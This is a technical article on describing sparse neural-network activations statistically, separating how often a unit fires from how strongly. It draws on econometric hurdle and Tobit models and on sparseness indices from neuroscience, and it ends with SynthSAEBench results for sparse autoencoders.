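# Statistical Description of Sparse Feature Activations in Neural Networks

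## The two parts of a sparse activation: how often and how strong

A neural network processes its input through layers of simple elements, each of which computes one number, called its activation. A language model's input is text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and every element produces an activation for every token. Many elements have an activation of zero on most tokens, and researchers call such activity sparse. Sparsity matters most in interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, because an element that responds to only one kind of text is far easier to explain than one that responds a little to everything.

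A description of a sparse activation has to cover how often the element is active and how large its value is when active. An average over all tokens combines the two, so an element that responds rarely but strongly can have the same average as one that responds often but weakly, even though a reader of the texts that activate them would find the two elements very different.

Economists and health researchers have long used statistical methods for this kind of data, which is exactly zero much of the time and varies continuously otherwise. Examples include a household's spending on cars and a patient's yearly medical costs. Min and Agresti (2002), in *Modeling Nonnegative Data with Clumping at Zero*, call such a variable semicontinuous, meaning that its distribution is continuous except for a lump of probability at zero.

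### Neurons, latents and the sparse autoencoder

A unit is anything with one activation value per input. The most familiar unit is the neuron, a hidden unit of the network itself, usually in one of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector separately in a language model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes how a neuron computes its activation. The neuron multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a learned constant, the bias. The result is the pre-activation, which a fixed nonlinear function turns into the activation. The simplest common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron with a ReLU fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero.

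Single neurons are often hard to explain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One hypothesis is that superposition causes this, and it motivates *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). A feature here is a property of the input, or the direction in the model's activations that represents it. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that spans many neurons, so each neuron contributes to several features.

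A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to pull these directions apart. Its hidden units are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than entries in the vector it takes in. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, with a ReLU as the nonlinearity, an autoencoder turns a vector of model activations a into latent activations f, and then into a reconstruction â:

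f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It gives each latent a pre-activation, which is high when a points in the direction of the latent's encoder weights, and the ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, by the latent's activation, sums the results and adds a constant vector. If only 30 latents are active on a token, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of 30 directions plus the constant.

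Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent activations. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that the penalty is there because a ReLU alone lets through many small positive values, and because an autoencoder without a penalty can reconstruct its input well without separating anything. A larger λ produces more zeros and a worse reconstruction. Later designs such as JumpReLU and TopK replace the plain ReLU with other rules for which latents fire.

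Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a single layer. The layer they studied had 512 neurons, and they extracted more than 4,000 features from it, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

The usual measure of an autoencoder's sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. A latent that fires on a fraction pᵢ of tokens adds pᵢ to that average, so L0 is the sum of all the firing frequencies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, of which 32 are active on each token, so the mean firing frequency is 32/4,096, or about 0.0078. This mean may not be typical of individual latents, because the firing frequencies have a long-tailed distribution even on a logarithmic scale.

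### The mean and variance of a unit that is usually zero

A unit's firing frequency p is the share of tokens on which it is active. Its firing strength is its activation on those tokens, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The unit's activation Y is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn from the distribution of firing strengths. Work on autoencoders uses the same form. For example, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) writes each coefficient in its simulated data as an on/off variable times a positive magnitude.

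The overall mean is immediate, because the zeros add nothing to it:

E[Y] = (1 − p) · 0 + p · μ = pμ

For the variance, start from the mean of the square. Among active tokens the squared strength averages σ² + μ², so E[Y²] = p(σ² + μ²). Subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

Var(Y) = p(σ² + μ²) − p²μ² = pσ² + p(1 − p)μ²

The term pσ² comes from variation in strength among the tokens where the unit fires. The term p(1 − p)μ² comes from the jumps between zero and the typical strength, and it would remain if the unit fired at the same strength every time. Neither formula depends on the shape of the distribution of strengths.

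Take a unit A with p = 0.001, μ = 10 and σ = 2, and a unit B with p = 0.1, μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.02. Over a million tokens, A fires about 1,000 times at around 10, while B fires about 100,000 times at around 0.1. Each unit's activations add up to about 10,000, so both have an overall mean of 0.01. The variance of A is 0.001 × 4 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 100 ≈ 0.104, and its standard deviation is about 0.32. The same formula gives B a variance of about 0.00094 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

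The overall standard deviation distinguishes A from B, which the mean cannot do. But these two numbers together still do not determine how a unit behaves, because it has three parameters, p, μ and σ. A unit with p = 0.002, μ = 5 and σ ≈ 5.2 has the same overall mean and variance as A, but it fires twice as often, half as strongly on average, and with far more variation in strength.

If A and B were latents in the autoencoder, they would add the same amount to the L1 penalty, which averages λ Σ pᵢμᵢ over tokens. B would add a hundred times as much as A to L0, but A would contribute more to the reconstruction. With decoder directions of length 1, the mean squared length of a latent's contribution is p(μ² + σ²), which is about 0.104 for A and 0.001 for B.

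The condition on length is needed because firing strength has no natural scale. Doubling the length of a latent's decoder vector and halving its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This rescaling also preserves the firing frequency and the ratio σ/μ, which measures how much the strength varies relative to its mean. That ratio is 0.2 for both A and B.

### One underlying variable or two separate parts

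Econometricians have argued over whether the frequency and amount of household spending can vary independently, and the same question applies to a unit's firing frequency and strength. Tobin (1958), in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables*, tied the two together in a model of spending on durable goods, which cannot be negative, as Amemiya notes in *Tobit Models*. Tobin assumed an underlying variable y* with a normal distribution. Observed spending equals y* when y* is positive and is zero otherwise. For a single unit with no explanatory variables, this Tobit model has only two parameters, the mean m and standard deviation s of y*. They determine both the firing frequency, Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the whole distribution of strengths. If s is constant, anything that makes the unit fire more often also makes it fire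 more strongly.

William Greene's textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* shows why this restriction matters, using an example about fire losses from Fin and Schmidt. Older buildings may catch fire more often, while a fire in a newer building may do costlier damage because the building is worth more. Age would then make losses more frequent but smaller, and a Tobit model has only one coefficient to represent both effects.

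Cragg (1971), in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables*, dropped the restriction by letting the size of a nonzero value depend on different parameters, or different variables, from those that determine the probability of a zero. For example, whether someone buys a car may depend on different factors from how much they spend on it. Statisticians call this a two-part model or, because a value must first get past zero, a hurdle model. Min and Agresti describe a 1983 version for medical spending that combines a logistic regression for whether there is any spending with a log-normal distribution for the amount.

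The two-part model is also easier to fit. Min and Agresti show that the likelihood of the medical-spending model splits into a factor that contains only the parameters for zero versus positive and a factor that contains only the parameters for size, so that a statistician can maximise each separately. For a single unit this reduces to counting and averaging: p is the share of tokens with a nonzero activation, and μ and σ come from the active tokens alone. (The count is rough for a rare unit. A would fire only about ten times in 10,000 tokens.)

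A histogram can help show which model suits a set of data. *Limited Dependent Variables* stresses that the Tobit model predicts many values just above zero as well as a spike at zero, a point users of the model often overlook. Data with a spike at zero, then a gap, then a hump further up do not fit the model.

The Tobit model is a restricted version of Cragg's, so an analyst can also test it formally by fitting both models and comparing their log-likelihoods. Greene runs this test on survey data about time spent in extramarital affairs, in which 4,313 of 6,366 married women reported none. The test statistic is 1,742 with nine degrees of freedom. The 5% critical value is about 17, so the test rejects the Tobit model. For one unit with no explanatory variables, the test would have one degree of freedom, because Cragg's model would have three parameters and the Tobit model two.

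### Two kinds of zero

Zero-inflated models are easy to confuse with hurdle models, but they make a different assumption about the zeros. In the original example, Lambert's zero-inflated Poisson model, a count is certain to be zero with probability π. Otherwise it follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν, which can also produce a zero, so the total probability of a zero is π + (1 − π)e^(−ν). *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* (Feng, 2021) illustrates the two kinds of zero with a survey of risky behaviour. Respondents who are never at risk give structural zeros, while those who are at risk but did nothing risky during the survey period give sampling zeros. A hurdle model treats all zeros alike and draws the positive counts from a distribution that cannot produce a zero. It can therefore also fit data with fewer zeros than a Poisson distribution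 would give, whereas a zero-inflated model can only add zeros.

Zero-inflated and two-part models are often the same when strengths are continuous, because there are no sampling zeros if the distribution of strengths puts no probability on exactly zero. The models differ when an underlying variable can fall below a threshold and be recorded as zero. *Statistical Analysis of Zero-Inflated Nonnegative Continuous Data* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2019) describes a zero-inflated Tobit model, in which some zeros are true zeros and others are values that fell below the threshold.

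Suppose 10,000 of a million tokens have the property a latent is meant to capture. On those tokens its pre-activation is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and on all others it is far below zero. The latent then fires on about 8,413 of the 10,000 tokens and misses the other 1,587. A two-part model gives a firing probability of p ≈ 0.0084 but does not distinguish between kinds of zeros. A zero-inflated Tobit model would divide the zeros into 990,000 tokens without the property and 1,587 tokens with the property where the latent fails to fire.

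That second number would be useful to anyone who wants to use the latent as a detector, but it is hard to estimate from the activations alone because quite different mixtures can fit the same data almost equally well. Liu and colleagues call this problem, identifiability, an important challenge for the model. Independent labels for which tokens have the property would largely solve it.

### A ReLU unit with a Gaussian pre-activation

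A ReLU computes Tobin's equation exactly, with the pre-activation in the role of y*, so one underlying variable determines both whether the unit fires and how strongly. Economists never observe y* when it is negative, but neural network researchers can record every pre-activation, including negative ones. Tobin's other assumption, that the underlying variable is normally distributed, remains uncertain for ReLU units.

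Suppose it does. *Limited Dependent Variables* gives the moments of a normal variable cut off from below, and with the cut at zero these are the moments of the firing strength. Write c = −m/s for the distance from the mean up to zero, counted in standard deviations, and φ for the standard normal density. Let R = φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)), a quantity known as the inverse Mills ratio. Then

p = 1 − Φ(c)

μ = m + sR

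σ² = s²[1 − R(R − c)]

With m = −3 and s = 1, the distance c is 3. The density there is 0.00443 and the probability beyond it 0.00135, so R is 3.283. The unit fires on 0.135% of tokens, with mean strength −3 + 3.283 ≈ 0.28 and variance 1 − 3.283 × 0.283 ≈ 0.071. The same steps for other means, still with s = 1, give these values:

| Pre-activation mean | Firing frequency p | Mean strength μ | Standard deviation σ | σ/μ |
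|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| −3 | 0.135% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

The mean pre-activation affects how often a unit fires far more than how strongly it fires. Raising this mean from −3 to −2 makes the unit fire 17 times as often but only about a third more strongly, so nearly all of the 22-fold rise in its overall mean activation comes from frequency. A low enough mean stops the unit from firing altogether. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces many latents that never fire to the average of the model's activations, which shifts their pre-activations permanently below zero.

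The last column matters most for a unit like A. A Gaussian density falls off almost exponentially far out in its tail, and an exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so σ/μ rises towards 1 as firing becomes rarer. Most firings are then weak. At a pre-activation mean of −3, half are below about 0.2.

Changing s does not help, since it scales μ and σ by the same factor. Under a single Gaussian, the firing frequency alone determines σ/μ. A unit that fires on one token in a thousand must have a ratio of about 0.94, but unit A's ratio is 0.2. To reach a mean strength of 10 at that frequency, the pre-activation would need a mean of about −112 and a standard deviation of about 36, and the strengths would then have a standard deviation of 9.4 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues describe the same failure more generally, noting that when zeros dominate, a Tobit model needs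 a very large spread to account for them and often fits badly as a result. A Gaussian produces a ratio of 0.2 if its mean is about five standard deviations above zero, but such a unit would fire on practically every token. Unit B does not fit either, since its ratio would have to be 0.87 at p = 0.1.

A pre-activation with two clusters would easily produce A. For example, it could have mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5 on 99.9% of tokens, and mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on the remaining 0.1%. The ReLU sets the first cluster to zero and passes on the second. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is 0 for a Gaussian, while kurtosis measures the weight of extreme values and is 3 for a Gaussian. This pre-activation has a skewness of about 8.5 and a kurtosis of about 183.

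Gurnee and colleagues recorded pre-activations over 100 million tokens in three small language models. They focused on universal neurons, which have counterparts that are active on the same inputs in models trained from other random starting points. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one of the models met their threshold for universality. The other neurons usually had skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. Universal neurons tended to have a strongly negative mean, a low firing frequency, and very high skewness and kurtosis, as expected of a neuron that responds to a single feature and is otherwise off. A single Gaussian therefore seems a fair first approximation for most neurons in these models, but a poor one for the neurons easiest to interpret.

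Even when activations look Gaussian, a Gaussian model can misestimate how often a rare unit fires. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined activations of GPT-2 neurons within single classes of text and found them close to normal, with skewness near zero and kurtosis of 3.7 on film reviews and 3.9 on encyclopedia entries. This small excess kurtosis hardly changes the middle of the distribution, but it affects the tail more. If activations followed a Student's t distribution with a kurtosis of 3.9, a unit with a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would fire over twice as often as the Gaussian formula predicts.

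## Single-number sparseness measures from studies of visual cortex

Neuroscientists wanted a single-number measure of sparseness long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. Much of their interest came from theory. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, trained an algorithm to find sparse descriptions of natural scenes. The elements it learned closely resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1 (a receptive field is the region of the visual field, and the pattern in it, that drives a neuron). Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, listed possible benefits of such a code, including lower energy use and more storage in associative memories. To find out whether real cortex is sparse in this sense, experimenters needed a measure they could compute from recorded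 firing rates. A neuron's firing rate is the number of brief electrical pulses, called spikes, that it sends per second, and it serves as the neuron's activation.

### One neuron on many images, or many neurons on one image

Lifetime sparseness describes how one neuron responds across many stimuli, while population sparseness describes how many neurons respond to one stimulus. A code can have either without the other, as these invented responses of four neurons to four stimuli show:

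| Stimulus | Synchronised code (neurons 1, 2, 3, 4) | One-neuron code (neurons 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |

In the synchronised code, each neuron is selective because it responds to only one of the four stimuli, but all the neurons respond to the same one. In the one-neuron code, only a quarter of the population responds to each stimulus, but the responding neuron is always neuron 1, so it is not selective. Both codes have four nonzero responses out of 16, so the overall share of zeros does not distinguish them.

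The same equations apply to the columns and the rows of such a table. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) note that earlier studies seemed to treat the two kinds of sparseness as interchangeable until Willmore and Tolhurst drew attention to the difference in 2001. Willmore and Tolhurst compared several model codes for images and found no correlation between population sparseness and the kurtosis of single neurons' responses. Although real neurons do not respond independently of one another, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) point out in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that the two kinds of sparseness would have the same average if they did.

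### The Treves–Rolls index

The most common measure in this literature is the Treves–Rolls index, which Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, applied to single neurons. If rᵢ is the firing rate on the i-th of n stimuli, the index is the squared mean over the mean square:

a = (Σ rᵢ/n)² / (Σ rᵢ²/n)

The sparseness measure *a* equals 1 for a neuron that responds equally to all *n* stimuli and 1/*n* for a neuron that responds to only one, so a lower value means a sparser response. Rolls and Tovee illustrate this with a neuron that is either silent or firing at one fixed high rate. If such a neuron has *a* = 0.2, it fires on 20% of the stimuli.

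The two-part model shows what happens when strength varies. The overall mean is pμ and the mean square is p(μ² + σ²), so

a = p²μ² / [p(μ² + σ²)] = p / (1 + σ²/μ²)

If a unit always fires at the same strength, σ is zero and a equals p. Any variation in strength lowers a below p, so a is a lower bound on firing frequency. For example, a unit that fires on one token in a thousand at constant strength has a = 0.001, but so does a unit that fires on two tokens in a thousand with σ = μ, because its index is 0.002/2.

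More generally, a depends only on a unit's overall mean and variance. The earlier unit with the same mean and variance as Unit A therefore has the same index, 0.00096, even though it fires twice as often. A unit can have a fairly low value without any zeros. For example, if it is active on every input and its strengths follow an exponential distribution, σ equals μ and a is 0.5.

Treating the index as a share of stimuli is therefore risky. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies a rescaled version to simulated motion-sensitive units and describes lifetime sparseness as the proportion of stimuli for which a unit is active. The original index equals that proportion only for units that respond equally strongly to every stimulus that activates them, and for such units the rescaled index falls as the proportion rises.

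### Recordings from macaques

Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 neurons in the temporal cortex of two macaques, chosen because they responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best other image. The monkeys saw 23 faces and 45 other images, mostly natural scenes. The mean sparseness index was 0.65. But these neurons also fire when there is nothing on the screen, one of them at 20 spikes per second. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate and set negative results to zero, the mean fell to 0.33. If each neuron were simply on or off, the same recordings would imply a response to about two-thirds of the images without the subtraction and about one-third with it. The index also depends on which images are used. With the spontaneous rate subtracted, it was 0.60 for faces alone.

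Rolls and Tovee gave more weight to the unsubtracted value, partly because the absolute rate is what a downstream neuron receives. Their reason for choosing this index at all was that it appears in the theory of memory. In the associative networks they consider, the number of patterns that can be stored and retrieved is roughly

k C / [a ln(1/a)]

where C is the number of modifiable connections per neuron and k is about 0.2 to 0.3. With C = 10,000 and k = 0.25, an index of 0.33 allows about 6,800 patterns. An index of 0.02, which is typical of the hippocampus, allows about 32,000. The theory covers neurons with graded firing rates, and the main quantity it needs from them is a itself. Here a single number is enough, because p and σ/μ matter almost entirely through their combined effect on a.

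Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, used the index to compare conditions. They wanted to know whether an image that extends beyond a V1 neuron's receptive field makes its responses sparser, and recorded from 61 neurons in two awake macaques. Each monkey held its gaze still while a movie reproduced what would pass over the receptive field if the animal were looking around a natural scene. The smallest movies covered only the receptive field, and the largest were four times as wide. Vinje and Gallant averaged a neuron's response to each of the n frames over repeated showings and computed

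S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

This reverses the index, so S is 0% when a neuron responds equally to all frames and 100% when it responds to only one. Mean S was 41% for the smallest movies and 52%, 61% and 62% for movies two, three and four times as wide. In one neuron, S rose from 16% to 53%.

With hundreds of frames, S is practically 1 − a, so the mean index fell from about 0.59 to 0.38. An index of 0.38 could come from a neuron that responds equally to 38% of frames or from one that responds to 76% of them with σ = μ. The wider image could therefore have raised S by silencing neurons on more frames or by making their responses more uneven. Vinje and Gallant examined individual frames for 36 of the neurons and found that the surroundings significantly changed the response on 29% of frames, with suppression outweighing excitation by about 4.5 to 1. Suppression tended to last for a whole simulated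 fixation, whereas excitation was often a burst just after a simulated eye movement, and both effects would raise S.

The value of S also depends on the length of the time window. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each fixation, mean S dropped from 41% to 23% for the smallest movies and from 62% to 45% for the largest, but the difference between the two sizes remained. The index is most trustworthy for comparisons like this one, where the neurons and the analysis stay the same and only one condition changes.

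Berkes and colleagues also argued that, although studies of V1 agreed that sparseness was high, they had no reference value for judging whether the cortex was optimising it. They therefore measured how sparseness changes. Under a model that optimises sparseness, it should rise as a young animal gains visual experience and fall under anaesthesia, which disrupts the connections that let neurons compete. The recordings showed the opposite in both cases. In 15 ferrets, from eye opening to adulthood, both lifetime and population sparseness fell with age, and in three rats both rose as anaesthesia deepened.

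Population sparseness is harder to measure because an experimenter has to record many neurons at once. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) reports such recordings from awake macaques. At a threshold of half the maximal response, only about 0.5% of the neurons responded to a given image, much sparser than earlier lifetime estimates had implied. However, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes the lifetime sparseness of V1 neurons as moderate, with wide variation between neighbouring cells.

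Some of this disagreement may come from the measures. For example, the always-active neuron described above, with exponentially distributed firing rates, has a moderate index of 0.5, but only about 2% of 1,000 images would drive it above half of its strongest response.

### Kurtosis

Kurtosis was another popular choice because it is high for a sparse neuron, which has many responses near zero and a few very large ones. Vinje and Gallant pooled the responses of all their neurons and found that kurtosis rose from 4.1 for the smallest movies to 10.2 for the largest.

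For a unit that is either off or on at a fixed strength, kurtosis depends on p alone. Set the strength to 1, since the scale cancels. The variance is then p(1 − p), and the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)]. Dividing this by the squared variance gives

kurtosis = [1 − 3p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

The kurtosis of an on-off unit that fires with probability p is about 998 at p = 0.001 and about 98 at p = 0.01. For rare units it is close to 1/p − 2, so it mostly reflects how rarely the unit fires. At p ≈ 0.21 the kurtosis is 3, the same as a Gaussian's, although the two distributions have very different shapes.

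When firing strength varies, the kurtosis of a unit that rarely fires is roughly 1/p multiplied by E[X⁴]/E[X²]², where p is the fraction of tokens on which the unit fires and X is its strength when it does. The second factor is 1 for constant strength and 6 for exponentially distributed strengths. A unit with exponential strengths that fires on six tokens in a thousand therefore has a kurtosis of about 1,000, about the same as an on-off unit that fires on one token in a thousand. The fourth power also makes the estimate depend heavily on the few largest activations in the sample.

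### The Gini and Hoyer measures

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six properties, four of which come from the study of wealth inequality. A list of activations in which a few values make up most of the total is like a society in which a few people hold most of the money.

| Property | Change to the list of values | Required effect on sparseness |
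|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some of a larger value to a smaller one | Falls |
| Scaling | Multiply every value by the same positive number | None |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to every value | Falls |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the whole list | None |
| Bill Gates | Keep increasing one value that is already very large | Rises |
| Babies | Add a zero | Rises |

Counting zeros fails the Robin Hood test because [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] both contain one zero. The version of kurtosis that Hurley and Rickard used, which does not subtract the mean, fails the Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies tests. In their simulations of on-off values, it also barely changed until nearly all the values were zero.

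Only the Gini index has all six properties. To compute it, sort the N values from smallest to largest, c₍₁₎ to c₍N₎, and let T be their total:

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c₍k₎/T) · (N − k + ½)/N

The Hoyer measure came second:

Hoyer = (√N − Σ cᵢ / √(Σ cᵢ²)) / (√N − 1)

The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning. Duplicating the list [0, 1, 3, 5] lowers its Hoyer value from 0.48 to 0.37. The problem disappears for long lists, and Hurley and Rickard note that both measures meet every criterion when the number of values is fixed.

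For a unit with non-negative activations, the Hoyer measure is a function of the Treves–Rolls index a. The ratio Σ cᵢ / √(Σ cᵢ²) equals √(N a), so Hoyer = (1 − √a)/(1 − 1/√N). The two measures therefore rank units identically by sparseness on any fixed set of tokens.

Under the two-part model, the Gini index also mixes firing frequency with firing strength. It equals 1 − p(1 − G), where G is the Gini index of the firing strengths alone. G is 0 for constant strengths and ½ for exponential strengths, so a unit with p = 0.001 and constant strength and a unit with p = 0.002 and exponential strengths both have a Gini index of 0.999. The two units also have equal values on the Treves–Rolls and Hoyer measures. Kurtosis separates them, at about 998 and 3,000, but it gives the same value to other pairs of units that differ in frequency and strength. Anyone who has the activations could report p and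 σ/μ instead.

Any single number with both the Babies and Robin Hood properties has this problem. Babies requires the score to rise when a unit is silent more often, and Robin Hood requires it to rise when the active values become more unequal, so less frequent silence can be offset by more unequal active values. Such a score is reasonable for measuring how concentrated a unit's total activity is, but not for measuring how often the unit fires.

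### Use on artificial neurons

Researchers now apply the same measures to artificial networks. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) trained networks with between 2 and 2,048 units to encode images of handwritten digits as firing rates. They computed the rescaled Treves–Rolls index over 1,000 images, as well as a simpler measure based on the share of units above a threshold. They report that sparseness rose with the number of units on both measures. The printed formula for the simpler measure gives the share above the threshold, which falls as a code becomes sparser, so the rise presumably refers to the share below it. The threshold measure is useful here because the index can rise when responses become more uneven, even if no unit responds less often.

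*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) separates frequency from magnitude more clearly in a study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Its lifetime sparsity is the share of samples on which a neuron's activation is within a tiny cutoff of zero, averaged over neurons. A separate Hoyer score measures how unevenly activation is spread over the neurons on each sample. Average lifetime sparsity always equals the average share of inactive neurons per sample, so it does not show how inactivity is distributed among neurons. It would be 75% for both the synchronised code and the one-neuron code above. The values for individual neurons would distinguish the two codes, because all four neurons are inactive on 75% of stimuli in the synchronised code, while in the one-neuron code one neuron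 is never inactive and the other three always are.

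## Simulated features with known firing rates and strengths

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check a latent's firing frequency and strength against the true values. Instead, they build artificial activations by choosing p, μ and σ for each feature and adding the features together into vectors like those inside a language model. They then train an autoencoder on these vectors and check whether it recovers the features.

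SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large benchmark with simulated features. Its standard version has 16,384 features, while earlier simulations often had fewer than ten. It extends the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which an on-off variable determines whether a feature fires and a Gaussian variable gives its strength. Statisticians often call this kind of distribution "spike-and-slab", where the spike is the probability concentrated at zero and the slab is the distribution of strengths.

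### How SynthSAEBench generates a vector

Each sample starts with one standard normal number gᵢ for every feature. Feature i fires if gᵢ is above the threshold

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

so a feature with p = 0.01 needs a value above 2.33. The numbers for different features are slightly correlated, which makes some pairs fire together more often than chance and others less often. The settings imply a typical correlation of about 0.05 in either direction.

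A feature that fires then receives a strength

cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

where εᵢ is a new standard normal number. This is a rectified Gaussian, but the ReLU seldom changes anything, because the mean strengths lie between 4 and 5 and most of the standard deviations are below 1. Unlike in a ReLU neuron, the strength does not depend on how far gᵢ exceeded its threshold. Frequency and strength have separate parameters, as in Cragg's model.

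The next rules link parent and child features, imitating the way a specific concept such as "golden retriever" implies a general one such as "dog". The benchmark has 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, with four children per parent, for 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one of four siblings can fire at a time. The generator also multiplies the child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's mean strength, so "golden retriever" tends to be stronger when "dog" is stronger.

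The last step adds everything up:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each direction dᵢ is a unit vector in 768 dimensions, and b is a constant vector of length 0.5. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation then pushes them apart. They cannot all be perpendicular to each other, because there are 21 times as many features as dimensions.

Firing frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, falling as a power of the feature's rank with an exponent of 0.5. Before rescaling, the hundredth feature fires a tenth as often as the first, and the rarest feature is 128 times rarer than the most common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rescale the frequencies to run from 0.4 to 0.0005, an 800-fold range. Mean strength declines linearly from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest. L0, counted here over the true features, is 34.

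### One feature followed through the recipe

One example feature has a target frequency of 0.02, a mean strength of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its parent is a root that fires on 10% of samples, with the same mean strength and standard deviation. Its three siblings also have a target frequency of 0.02.

The parent is inactive 90% of the time, so the feature would fire far too rarely if the generator used the threshold for p = 0.02 directly. The generator therefore divides 0.02 by the parent's firing rate of 0.1, which gives 0.2. It then multiplies by 1 + 3 × (0.02/0.1) = 1.6 to allow for losses to siblings. The resulting sampling probability is 0.32, and the threshold is Φ⁻¹(0.68) ≈ 0.47.

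Over a million samples, gᵢ exceeds this threshold about 320,000 times. The parent is also active on about 32,000 of those. When several siblings pass the threshold together, the generator picks one at random, and our feature survives on about 19,700 samples. Its final frequency is therefore 0.0197, very close to the target. (This calculation ignores the small correlations between features.)

Suppose ε is 0.6 on one of these samples. The feature's strength is then 5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 5.3. If the parent fires at 5.5, which is 1.1 times its mean, the strength rises to 5.83, and the feature adds 5.83 times its direction to the vector. Scaling by the parent leaves the mean strength at 5 but raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.71, so σ/μ is 0.14 instead of 0.10.

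An autoencoder receives only the sum. The simplest way to estimate the feature's strength from the sum is to take its dot product with the feature's direction. This gives 5.83 plus interference from the other active features, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are not exactly orthogonal and typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude. With 33 other features at strengths near 5, the interference has a standard deviation of about √33 × 5 × 0.036 ≈ 1, so a firing at strength 5 is easy to distinguish from interference but a firing at strength 1 is not.

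### How five types of autoencoder scored

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect autoencoders for language models to be too narrow as well. They trained five types on 200 million samples each:

- The standard type uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.
- BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in each batch of samples, as many as it takes to reach a chosen L0.
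- Matryoshka is a BatchTopK autoencoder that must also reconstruct the vector from its first 128 latents alone, then its first 512 and its first 2,048, which encourages it to put general features first.
- Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time. At each step it takes the direction that best fits what remains of the vector and subtracts that direction's contribution.

The benchmark scores reconstruction by explained variance and directions by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosine similarity between the paired directions. The firing F1 measures whether latents are active on the right samples. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a latent's firings on which the matching feature is active) and recall (the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fires), so it is high only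 if both are high.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these averages over five training runs:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Firing F1, L0 = 25 | Firing F1, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| JumpReLU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Matryoshka | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
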